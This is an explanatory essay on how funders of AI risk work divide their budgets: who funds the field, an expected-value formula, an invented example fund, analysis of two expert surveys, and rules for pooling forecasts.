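# How funders of AI risk work combine threat forecasts with judgements of importance

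## What a funder of AI risk work has to combine

Some foundations, private donors and government bodies pay for work on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). They fund research into making AI systems do what their developers intend, tests for dangerous abilities, defences against engineered diseases, and people who draft new laws or argue for them. No funder has money for all of it, so each has to split a fixed budget among work on different dangers. The worst of those dangers have never occurred, so funders have no track record to go by.

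A funder usually starts from a list of threat models, which are descriptions of how AI could cause great harm. One is a takeover by misaligned AI, in which AI systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend end up in control. Another is a pandemic that somebody starts with an AI system's help, and a third is a seizure of power by people using AI. The funder pays for programmes, which are bodies of work that each address one or more threat models. For example, alignment research addresses takeover by studying how to give AI systems the intended aims.

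Funders get two kinds of advice about how to divide the money. Forecasters give them forecasts, which are stated probabilities that a defined event will happen by a given date. Experts, donors and the public tell them how much each outcome would matter. Strictly, a valuation is a judgement of how good or bad an outcome would be if it happened, regardless of how likely it is. For example, someone can think an AI takeover is very unlikely and also think it would be the worst thing that could happen.

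### Who pays, and how much

Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025) is by far the largest funder of AI risk work, and most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $351m to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field) in 2025, up from $168m in 2024, and expects to pass $1bn in 2026. It committed $352m in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025. These figures exclude its biosecurity grants, which were $65m in 2025 and more than $150m so far in 2026.

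The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum that covers eleven funders, is the best overview of the rest of the field. The table lists the five largest. It uses Coefficient Giving's own figures instead of the bulletin's estimate for 2025, and gives the range that the Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to distribute in 2026.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 ($m) | Expected in 2026 ($m) |
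|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker, mainly for Tuna and Moskovitz | 351 | over 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors, with funds of its own | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that controls the AI company OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Organises grant rounds for the investor Jaan Tallinn | 35 | 20–40 |

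The eleven funders' combined total is about $500m for 2025 and $1.8bn for 2026. These figures are rough, partly because some grants are counted twice when one funder on the list gives to another. The 2026 figure for Longview is double the half-year growth in a total on its website. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's range includes separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, at $2–4m each. Errors of this size are still too small to account for the growth. The growth also starts from a low base. In notes for a talk, Manifund (2025), a platform for funding such projects, put safety spending at $100–500m a year, when spending on AI as a whole was hundreds of billions.

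Individual donors often give through pooled funds, where a small staff picks the grants. Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* is about one such fund, the ECF. Another, the Long-Term Future Fund, made more than 820 grants worth just under $35m from 2017 on. EA Funds, which ran it, is now closing it and opening a Transformative AI Fund with about $1m of seed money. EA Funds argues that pooling helps because donors acting alone mostly hear about organisations that are easy to find, which tend to need extra money least.

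Governments also pay for some of the work. Michael Dickens, who reviewed the field for the research group Rethink Priorities, lists the UK's AI Security Institute among the bodies with recent calls for research proposals. Some foundations fund AI work because of other concerns. *Humanity AI's First $18M* (Griffin, 2026) describes a fund that ten foundations launched with a promise of $500m over five years; $3m of its first grants went to a project on AI and civics.

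Money from shares in AI companies could far exceed all of these sums. The OpenAI Foundation held assets of about $167bn at the end of 2025, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), in which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed the New York Times. It gave away only about $41m that year, then approved $1bn of grants in roughly eight months of 2026 and paid out several hundred million. It has also promised $25bn with no time frame, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). Much of this money is unrelated to the threat models above. Health research is a major focus, and the foundation's "AI resilience" programme covers safer tools for young users as well as model safety and biological threats, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026).

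Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went public late in 2026 at a valuation of $1.5tn. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112bn at the offering price, according to the Associated Press story in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The company is putting another 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. Together with a scheme that matches employees' donations, this commits roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares to public purposes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. Those purposes are broad, and the company's examples for the new fund include help with AI's effects on jobs and direct payments to groups of people. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

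Nan Ransohoff, at the payments company Stripe, estimates that AI wealth could add $37–100bn a year in intended giving across all causes. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* thinks this may be far too high or far too low. It may be too high because Ransohoff assumes that donors will give about 10% a year, while the wealthy of earlier booms gave 1–1.5%. At those rates, the bottom of her range falls to something like $4–6bn. Even a modest fraction of that would add a lot to what funders now spend on AI risk, so deciding how to divide the money is more pressing than it was in 2024.

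### The value of a grant

The usual starting point is expected value: the sum, over possible outcomes, of probability times value. Take one threat. Call its probability *p* and its badness *b*, so that the expected harm is *p × b*. A grant that removes a share *s* of the probability leaves an expected harm of *p × (1 − s) × b*. The grant is worth the difference:

*value of a grant = p × s × b*

Suppose the threat has a probability of 10% and a badness of 100, and the grant cuts that probability by 1%, from 10% to 9.9%. Then the grant is worth 0.10 × 0.01 × 100, or 0.1 units of badness.

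Forecasters supply *p*, and stakeholders, the people whose judgement of outcomes the funder has decided to heed, supply *b*. Neither group supplies *s*. A forecaster who puts the chance of a takeover at 10% has not said how far another $10m of research would change that figure, and a donor who dreads a takeover doesn't know either. In practice the funder's staff have to judge *s* from the proposals they receive, even if they never write a number down. Very few people may be involved. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs the approval of one person besides the investigator who handles it.

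The size of *s* also depends on how much money a programme already has. A programme's marginal value, the good done by its next dollar, usually falls as the programme grows, because the most promising projects get money first. Manifund gives part-time grantmakers small budgets of their own because, it argues, many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional's last $100,000. Marginal value can fall steeply when funding grows faster than the number of people who can put it to use. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its work, and EA Funds expects a shortage of organisations able to use the money that is coming.

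A grant can have a negative *s*. Dickens favours spending more on advocacy for AI regulation, but he believes much past advocacy backfired because talk about AI's future importance encouraged people to build it.

His review also shows why a funder should be careful with a plain statement that some risk is or isn't a priority. He sets aside AI-enabled coups and digital sentience (the possibility that AI systems have experiences of their own) because he sees no path to solving these problems in time, which concerns *s*, and because he finds their importance hard to weigh, which mostly concerns *b*. Neither reason is that coups are unlikely, but a reader who saw only his list of priorities would have no way to know that.

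Surveys raise the same difficulty. An importance rating is a survey answer about how much a risk matters or deserves resources, and it may mix probability, valuation, neglect (how little others are spending) and tractability (how much effort would help). A funder who uses such a rating as *b* and multiplies it by a forecast may therefore count probability twice. For example, if two threats are equally bad but one has a 10% probability and the other 5%, the first deserves twice the weight. If the ratings already reflect that two-to-one ratio, multiplying them by the forecasts makes it four to one.

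The formula is incomplete even when every input is accurate. It assumes a threat either happens or doesn't, so it leaves out the benefit of measures that reduce severity, such as stockpiles of protective equipment that would make a pandemic less bad without making it less likely. It also covers only one threat at a time, although a law that requires safety tests could affect several. A funder can add terms for these effects, but the three basic terms are enough to produce the disagreement described below.

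### An example fund

This fund and its numbers are invented. It has three programmes, each aimed at one threat model: alignment work (takeover by misaligned AI), pandemic work (an AI-assisted pandemic), and power-seizure work (people using AI to seize power). Two panels of forecasters have given the fund probabilities for these outcomes, all over the same period. Two stakeholders have rated how bad each outcome would be on a scale that runs to 100.

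| | Takeover by misaligned AI | AI-assisted pandemic | Seizure of power by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel 1, probability | 10% | 3% | 5% |
| Panel 2, probability | 0.5% | 3% | 5% |
| Stakeholder X, badness | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Stakeholder Y, badness | 100 | 90 | 20 |

The panels' forecasts differ only for takeover, by a factor of twenty. Both stakeholders gave takeover the top score of 100. X thinks a seizure of power is worse than a pandemic, perhaps because it could end political freedom permanently. Y, who may be counting deaths, thinks a pandemic is far worse than a seizure of power. The shared score of 100 sets the top of each person's scale, but it doesn't establish that one point represents the same amount of importance to X as to Y.

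Every $10m that the fund gives to a programme removes 1% of the probability of that programme's threat. Real programmes would differ, but with an equal rate *s* does not affect the ranking, so any disagreement comes from the forecasts and the valuations. The fund can then score each programme by multiplying the probability in percent by the badness and dividing by 100. A score of 10 means that $10m removes 0.1 units of expected badness, as in the calculation above.

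| Forecasts from | Badness from | Alignment work | Pandemic work | Power-seizure work | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel 1 | Stakeholder X | 10.0 | 1.2 | 3.0 | Alignment work |
| Panel 1 | Stakeholder Y | 10.0 | 2.7 | 1.0 | Alignment work |
| Panel 2 | Stakeholder X | 0.5 | 1.2 | 3.0 | Power-seizure work |
| Panel 2 | Stakeholder Y | 0.5 | 2.7 | 1.0 | Pandemic work |

How much a disagreement about values matters to this fund depends on which forecast it accepts. If the fund believes Panel 1, X and Y both rank alignment work first and disagree only about second place, so it can send its next $10m to alignment work without resolving their disagreement. If it believes Panel 2, both stakeholders rank alignment work last, and where the money goes depends on how the fund resolves their disagreement about the other options.

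Alignment work ranks first if the probability of takeover exceeds 3% under X's valuations, or 2.7% under Y's. The panels' forecasts, 10% and 0.5%, are far enough from these thresholds that a small revision to either would not change the ranking. The fund needs a way to choose between the panels or to pool their forecasts into a single probability.

The fund also needs an accurate estimate of *s*, which neither the forecasters nor the stakeholders supplied. Suppose Panel 1's forecasts are correct, but alignment research is harder than the fund assumed, and $10m removes only 0.1% of the probability of takeover. The score for alignment work drops from 10.0 to 1.0. Power-seizure work then ranks first for X and pandemic work for Y, exactly as under Panel 2, so a tenfold error in *s* would redirect the money in the same way as the twentyfold gap between the panels.

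## Where forecasts and importance ratings come apart

Since September 2025, two teams have asked people who work on AI risk how dangerous the threats are and which ones worry them most or deserve more money. In both surveys, people's priorities were hard to predict from their estimates of the danger. This mismatch comes partly from real disagreement and partly from the wording of the questions.

### The Delphi study

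For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. The list of risks came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into 24 types.

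For each risk in their own field, experts estimated the probability of five levels of harm over the next five years, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. The table shows three of the ten kinds of harm the scale covered.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| 2. Minor | Injuries but no deaths | $10,000–1m | Election interference |
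| 3. Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1m–100m | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100m–10bn | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100bn or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce them. These are the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual:

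| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing between developers or states) | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

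The order within this list means little, because the scores are nearly identical and the intervals overlap. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe.

Mean severity is also a poor guide for a funder who cares mostly about the worst outcomes. It averages the numbers assigned to the severity levels, so the step from severe to catastrophic counts the same as the step from negligible to minor. For example, a risk with a 40% chance of severe harm and a 60% chance of substantial harm scores 3.4, higher than the 3.2 for a risk with a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 90% chance of substantial harm. This seems to have affected the ranking. Experts gave a higher chance of catastrophe to AI that pursues its own goals against human ones (about 17%) than to false information, but only false information made the top five.

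The estimated chances of catastrophe are high partly because the threshold is low. One expert wrote that AI financial scams already cost more than $20bn a year, which would add up to $100bn within five years. Another noted that if a million software engineers on $100,000 each lost a year's work, that would count as catastrophic even if society were flourishing. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that forecasting tournaments with a much stricter threshold produced estimates of 0.01–0.35% by 2030.

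It's also unclear how much of this harm AI would add. When Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a co-author of the study, announced the results, reader Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. If they would barely change, AI may have become associated with dangers that already existed. Work on AI would then prevent less harm than one would expect from the figures.

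Mitigations lowered the mean severity of every risk by 0.36 to 0.53 points. With mitigations, the chance of catastrophe was still at least 5% for all 24 risks and above 10% for five of them: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

A funder would be wrong to use these drops as estimates of *s*, the share of a threat's probability that a grant removes. The largest drops were in risks that started high, and Saeri and colleagues can't tell whether experts thought those risks were easier to reduce, knew that work on them was already under way, or just had more room to lower their numbers. The scenario description was brief, so experts may have imagined quite different policies. And a drop from 21.5% to 12% reflects the efforts of governments and organisations everywhere, so it is little help in estimating what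 an extra $10m would do.

### The experts' top concerns

In a separate question, all 272 experts saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that they were "most concerned about causing harm" over the next five years. They most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). If everyone had picked three at random, each risk would have got 12.5%, so even these five were chosen only about twice as often as they would be by chance.

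Three of these five were also in the top five by severity. The widest reported gap was for overreliance and unsafe use, which ranked 8th by concern and 20th by severity. This category includes emotional dependence on chatbots and acting on bad AI advice in a medical emergency.

Saeri and colleagues suggest two explanations. Experts rated severity only in their own fields but chose concerns from the whole list, so they may have picked risks that come easily to mind in fields they know less about. They may also care about things the severity scale doesn't capture.

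At least one expert's comments support the second explanation. This expert deliberately left out risks that were very likely but that governance or technical safeguards would probably deal with soon. The expert chose overreliance because it would be hard to prevent or reverse, and because it could change how people judge truth and responsibility. None of the ten kinds of harm on the scale covers that change very well.

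One comment can't explain the choices of a whole panel, but a funder could use the public data to test the salience explanation. Overreliance was a field of expertise for 111 of the 272 experts. If those 111 also ranked it about 8th by concern, unfamiliarity can't be the reason. The gap may also be smaller than it looks, because typical severity scores cluster around "substantial" and twelve places in the ranking could represent a small difference in score.

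The study's scale also treats very different harms as equal, which matters to anyone dividing a budget. Saeri and colleagues concede that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million, but both death tolls fall in the scale's top level. The example fund's stakeholders disagree about this kind of comparison. X thinks a seizure of power is worse than a pandemic, and Y thinks the reverse.

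A different group judged each risk, from 34 people for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Specialists may worry more than others about their own subject, so part of the difference between two risks' scores may come from who scored them. Respondents were also not asked how tractable each risk was, so the paper describes its priorities as based on "perceived danger". A funder who followed the ranking could therefore spend its whole budget on a risk that funding can't reduce.

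### The Summit survey

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for leaders of work on existential risk (threats of human extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's future). In February 2026 the organisers surveyed people due to attend, and 59 agreed to make their answers public.

The median respondent gave a 25% probability to "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The organisers also asked whether, "on the current margin", the community should direct more or fewer resources to various risks, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state, scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for it. Work on making the future better, beyond avoiding disaster, scored +0.51,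 and takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14.

People who see a one in four chance of losing everything still leaned slightly towards spending less on the threat that alignment researchers have worried about for years. These two answers are compatible for a few reasons.

The 25% covers every cause, and the organisers did not ask for separate probabilities of takeover by AI and by people. One respondent thought full extinction would be hard to bring about and put most of their probability on the indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Respondents also understood disempowerment differently. One excluded futures in which human preferences keep a major influence, even if humans as they exist today aren't around. Another counted disempowerment but thought it might not make the future bad.

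The spending question was about changes from current spending. Someone who thinks misaligned AI should get 60% of the money but believes it already gets 70% will answer "less", even though it is their top priority. One respondent said that all the issues were extremely important and that their answers focused on which seemed most neglected.

The average preference for spending less on misaligned takeover was also tiny. The mean of the 59 answers was −0.14, so it would have been zero if about eight people had each answered one step higher. The preference came almost entirely from people with longer timelines for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the organisers defined as AI that can fully automate over 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. Respondents who saw at least a 50% chance of AGI by 2032 leaned towards more money for misaligned takeover, while those who expected AGI later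 leaned substantially towards less. People with shorter timelines also tended to give higher probabilities of existential catastrophe, though the correlation was weak (−0.25). Respondents therefore probably disagreed about money partly because their forecasts differed.

The organisers then asked which sub-fields most needed significantly more resources, and let respondents choose up to three. Advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy ranked highest. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth of 14. Respondents may have kept the same view of the threat from misaligned AI but changed their minds about the best way to reduce it, since a law that requires safety tests could also make a takeover less likely.

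Several people criticised the survey when the results came out. The most detailed criticism was that the organisers had invited people with largely shared beliefs, given them a reading list in which prominent people argued for more work on AI-enabled human takeover, and then presented their survey answers as the view of the field's leaders. The critic guessed that the invited group represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Another commenter listed groups with different outlooks, including campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine learning researchers, and objected to averaging the views of major thinkers with those of much less influential people. An attendee thought about half of the listed groups were decently represented.

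One of the organisers agreed that an event about existential risk selects for certain views, that talks and popular memos had promoted work on human takeover, and that some people answered after reading the memos. But he thought the critic overstated this influence. Soon after launch, attendees' votes determined which memos were prominent, and many attendees had probably answered before reading any, though he admitted he didn't have full data on this.

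If the organisers know when people answered and when they opened the memos, they could compare early respondents with late ones. Until someone does that, the +0.78 is weak evidence of what the wider field thinks. It's somewhat better evidence that this group wanted a change, since 43 of 59 is a large majority and at least some of them must have held the view beforehand.

The same critic found the spending question confusing, and the organiser did not address that point. Some respondents may have wanted the whole field to grow and voted for more spending on everything. Others may have assumed a fixed total, so that more spending in one area required less in another. The mean of −0.14 could easily reflect how many people read the question each way.

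### What an importance rating measures

The obvious reason for two people to rate the same threat differently is that they disagree about how likely it is. This seems to explain part of the split between Summit respondents with different timelines. Saeri and colleagues found that severity estimates differed most in the probability assigned to catastrophe, especially for misalignment and power centralisation, where there is no historical record to go by.

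People can also agree on the probability of an outcome and disagree about how much it matters. For example, a Delphi expert who commented on the welfare of AI systems was more than 99.999% sure that the risk was nothing, but thought that if AI systems could suffer, people might instantly cause far more suffering than all factory farming ever has. Someone who gave the same probability but cared less about suffering in machines would rate the risk close to zero.

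Neglect also influences these judgements. A Delphi expert picked loss of human agency partly because they expected it to be "highly neglected" over the next five years. A Summit respondent wanted less spent on AI-enabled bioterrorism because they thought national security agencies would probably handle it but were more likely to be a source of authoritarian risks. Someone could hold that view and still think bioterrorism is both likely and terrible.

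Tractability can move a rating in either direction. One Summit respondent wanted "much more" spent on slowing or pausing AI, while admitting it would be very difficult, because the alternatives looked fragile. Another rated human takeover highly partly because politicians and the public might find the threat easier to understand. In the formula for the value of a grant, both neglect and tractability affect *s*. Neglect can also affect *p*, because a threat that other people are about to deal with is less likely to happen.

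Finally, people may answer a different question from the one the researchers meant to ask, or readers may misunderstand it. The Delphi study's severity scale did not cover harm to AI systems, so some experts who rated AI welfare were mostly expressing uncertainty about the question. Saeri and colleagues therefore left those ratings out of their main charts and warned readers not to take the low scores as a judgement that the risk is unimportant.

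The experts chose the risks they were most concerned would cause harm within five years, but the study's own web pages describe this question differently. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes the exercise as asking which risks "matter most", and MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* presents the concern rankings as showing which risks "deserve the most attention". These are different questions, because someone can be very concerned about a harm but think that nobody can do much about it, in which case it may not deserve much of a funder's attention.

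### Counting probability twice

The most damaging misuse of an importance rating is to treat it as a valuation and multiply it by a forecast. Suppose a rater gives a threat probability *q*, and the rating is roughly the threat's expected harm, *q × b*, where *b* is the harm if the threat occurs. A fund that multiplies this rating by its preferred forecast *p* gets *p × q × s × b* instead of *p × s × b*, so the result still includes the rater's probability, which the fund meant to replace.

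This can change the decision. Suppose the example fund accepts Panel 1's forecasts and wants to use Stakeholder Y's values. Y agrees with Panel 2 that takeover by misaligned AI is very unlikely. The fund asks Y how important each threat is, rather than how bad each outcome would be. Y multiplies badness by probability and scales the results so that the highest is 100.

| | Takeover by misaligned AI | AI-assisted pandemic | Seizure of power by people |
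|---|---|---|---|
| Y's valuation | 100 | 90 | 20 |
| Y's own probability | 0.5% | 3% | 5% |
| Y's importance rating | 19 | 100 | 37 |
| Panel 1's probability | 10% | 3% | 5% |
| Score using Y's valuation | 10.0 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Score using Y's importance rating | 1.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 |

Alignment work ranks well ahead when the fund uses the valuations, but pandemic work gets the money when it uses the importance ratings. The fund believes it has adopted Panel 1's forecasts, but the ratings it uses still reflect Y's doubts about takeover. Nobody at the fund would notice, because a rating of 19 looks just like a judgement that takeover wouldn't be so bad.

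If the fund also knows Y's probabilities, it can recover the valuations by dividing each rating by the matching probability. But when the probability is small, a small error in it can change the result a lot. If Y reports 1% for takeover when the rating reflected 0.5%, the recovered valuation falls by half, and takeover goes from slightly worse than a pandemic to much less bad than one. People also don't multiply exactly when they give ratings, and many surveys offer only five possible answers. It's safer to ask for the valuations directly.

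A funder could easily make the same mistake with the Delphi study, because "severity" sounds like a measure of badness alone. The study's mean severity scores already weight each level of harm by its probability. Dangerous capabilities and false information have almost the same score, 3.49 and 3.44. A funder who multiplied these scores by the chances of catastrophe, 21.5% and 12.8%, would count the chance of catastrophe twice and give dangerous capabilities 1.7 times the weight of false information.

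### Questions that keep the parts separate

Survey questions often combine a forecast with a value judgement, and some of these are harder to interpret than a plain importance rating. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, surveyed people who work on US national security. According to IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% of respondents put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the most they would accept to keep the US ahead in AI. IST's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that over half put the risk of loss of control at or above the level they consider acceptable. A funder can't infer either a probability or a valuation from these answers, because someone who expects a 40% chance of disaster and would tolerate 30% gives the same answer as someone who expects 1% and would tolerate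 0.5%.

The older survey in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* took a better approach by asking two versions of the question about risk, in case the answers differed greatly. It went to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Someone who thought misalignment would remain a serious danger even after an enormous research effort might give a lower probability to the version about too little safety research. The difference between a person's two answers roughly indicates how much they think research can help.

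A funder could use questions like these for a seizure of power:

| What the funder wants to know | Question |
|---|---|
| Probability | What is the probability that a group uses AI to seize control of a major government by the end of 2035, if current efforts continue? |
| Valuation | Suppose this has already happened. How bad is it compared with a pandemic that kills 10 million people? |
| Neglect | How much will other funders spend on preventing it over the next two years? |
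| Tractability | If a capable team spent an extra $10m on preventing it, what would the probability be instead? |
| Overall priority | Here is what each programme receives now. How would you divide an extra $100m among them? |

The wording "suppose this has already happened" removes the event's likelihood from the question. Naming a particular pandemic gives everyone the same point of comparison, which the Delphi scale lacked. The last question fixes the total, which avoids the ambiguity in the Summit survey, and it also provides a check on the other answers. A respondent whose first four answers favour pandemic work but who gives most of the $100m to alignment may have misread something, or may care about a factor the funder didn't ask about.

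Testing the questions beforehand also helps. Saeri and colleagues had six experts explain their reasoning aloud as they answered draft questions, and learned that the original $10bn threshold for catastrophic financial loss was too low. Raising it left a gap in the scale. A loss of $50bn now falls between severe and catastrophic, and at least one participant asked how to classify losses in that range.

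Even with careful wording, people may find it hard to say how bad an event would be without thinking about how likely it is. A funder can test for this by showing a random half of respondents a high published forecast for the event and the other half a low one, then asking everyone how bad the event would be. If the group that saw the high forecast rates the event as worse, the ratings still partly reflect how likely people think it is.

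## Pooling forecasts and forecasting what a grant changes

A fund that asks for probabilities and valuations separately can still get different probabilities for the same threat. The example fund has two for takeover by misaligned AI, 10% from Panel 1 and 0.5% from Panel 2, but its formula takes only one. The fund could pool them using any of several common rules, and its choice determines where the money goes.

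### The pooling rules

The simplest rule is the arithmetic mean, which adds the *n* probabilities and divides by *n*:

*pooled p = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n*

For takeover this gives (10% + 0.5%) / 2, or 5.25%. The median is the middle forecast when all are ranked by size. With only two forecasts, it lies halfway between them, so it is also 5.25%. In a larger group the two rules can differ a lot, because one extreme forecast moves the mean but hardly affects the median.

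The geometric mean of odds works with odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

*odds = p / (1 − p)*

*pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)*

*pooled p = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds)*

A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111, and 0.5% means odds of 1 to 199, or 0.00503. The square root of the product of these odds is 0.0236, which converts to a probability of 2.31%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer, so people also call this rule averaging log odds.

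Extremising raises the pooled odds to a power *a* greater than 1, which pushes the probability away from 50%. The usual reason for doing this is that individual forecasters tend to be underconfident. With *a* = 1.5, the pooled probability of 2.31% becomes 0.36%.

A fund can also give some forecasters more weight than others, for example because of their track records. The weights *w* add up to 1. A weighted arithmetic mean is *w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …*. A weighted geometric mean raises each forecaster's odds to the power of that forecaster's weight, then multiplies the results together.

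The table shows how these rules affect the example fund. The numbers in brackets are the scores of alignment work and its strongest rival, with the higher score first.

| Rule | Pooled probability of takeover | Ranked first under X's values | Ranked first under Y's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean or median | 5.25% | Alignment work (5.25 against 3.0) | Alignment work (5.25 against 2.7) |
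| Geometric mean of odds | 2.31% | Power-seizure work (3.0 against 2.31) | Pandemic work (2.7 against 2.31) |
| The same, extremised with *a* = 1.5 | 0.36% | Power-seizure work (0.72 against 0.36) | Pandemic work (0.49 against 0.36) |
| Geometric mean of odds, 75% weight on Panel 1 | 4.87% | Alignment work (4.87 against 3.0) | Alignment work (4.87 against 2.7) |

The panels agree about the other two threats, so only extremising changes their probabilities. It lowers the probability of the pandemic from 3% to 0.54% and that of the seizure of power from 5% to 1.19%.

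The panels' forecasts and the stakeholders' values are the same in the first and second rows. With the arithmetic mean and X's values, alignment work ranks first as long as Panel 1 gets at least 26% of the weight. With the geometric mean of odds, Panel 1 needs at least 59%. A fund that uses the arithmetic mean would therefore have to give Panel 2 almost three times as much weight as Panel 1 before it moved money away from alignment work.

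### What each rule keeps and loses

When exactly one of several events must happen, the arithmetic mean of experts' probabilities still adds up to 100% across the events. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a forum post that argues for the arithmetic mean, gives an example with three experts and three such events. Each expert gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. The arithmetic mean is one third for each event, which totals 100%. The geometric mean of odds gives 32.5% for each, which totals 97.5%, and the median gives 25% for each, which totals 75%.

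A fund would run into this problem if it split a threat into parts. Suppose a takeover could start either inside an AI company or after a system's release. Panel 1 gives these routes 9% and 1%, and Panel 2 gives them 0.1% and 0.4%. The geometric mean of odds is 0.99% for the first route and 0.63% for the second. Together these make 1.62%, whereas the figure for takeover as a whole was 2.31%. The estimate falls by about 30% just because the fund split the threat in two. The arithmetic mean gives 5.25% either way.

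One reader of the post suggested rescaling the results to add up to 100%. The author objected that the probability of the first event would then depend on whether anyone had asked about the other two.

The geometric mean of odds handles new evidence better than the arithmetic mean because it gives the same result whether the fund pools the forecasts before or after updating them. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity. Suppose a safety test has a worrying result, and both panels agree that it triples the odds of a takeover. Panel 1 moves from 10% to 25%, and Panel 2 from 0.5% to 1.5%. The fund can pool these new forecasts, or it can triple the odds of its old pooled forecast. With the geometric mean of odds, it gets 6.6% either way. With the arithmetic mean, it gets 13.2% if it pools the new forecasts and 14.3% if it triples the odds of the old pooled forecast.

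This flaw is less serious than it looks. Panel 1 thought takeover was more likely, so it had more reason to expect a worrying test result. If the fund credits Panel 1 for this by raising its weight from 50% to 54%, the arithmetic mean of the new forecasts is also 14.3%.

The rules also respond differently to very low forecasts. If Panel 2 lowered its forecast from 0.5% to 0.05%, the arithmetic mean would fall only from 5.25% to 5.03%, while the geometric mean of odds would fall from 2.31% to 0.74%. People who favour the geometric mean see this as an advantage, because a careful forecaster needs strong evidence to go that low. But a careless forecaster can go that low without it, and under the geometric mean a single forecast of exactly zero makes the pooled probability zero, whatever the other forecasts are.

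One reply to the post gives a good example against the arithmetic mean. Nine people say a lottery ticket has a one in 100 million chance of winning, and a tenth says one in ten. The arithmetic mean is about one in 100, which would make the ticket a bargain. Another reader answered with a case where the odd one out is right. Ten people estimate your chance of catching, within a year, a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine work from the length of the sequence and give tiny numbers, but the tenth has looked the sequence up and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. The numbers are the same in both cases, so a fund has to know how its forecasters arrived at them.

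If the fund thinks one panel is right and has no idea which, it should use the arithmetic mean. A 50% chance that the probability is 10% and a 50% chance that it is 0.5% give an overall probability of 5.25%, which is the figure to use in an expected-value calculation. Many people who otherwise prefer the geometric mean accept this exception.

The geometric mean is easier to justify when forecasters watch the same evidence build up and some have seen more of it than others. In a simulation by one of the post's readers, each expert saw the same changing forecast at a random moment, and nobody knew who had looked last. Later forecasts tended to be more extreme, so averaging log odds, which gives extreme forecasts more influence, beat averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings.

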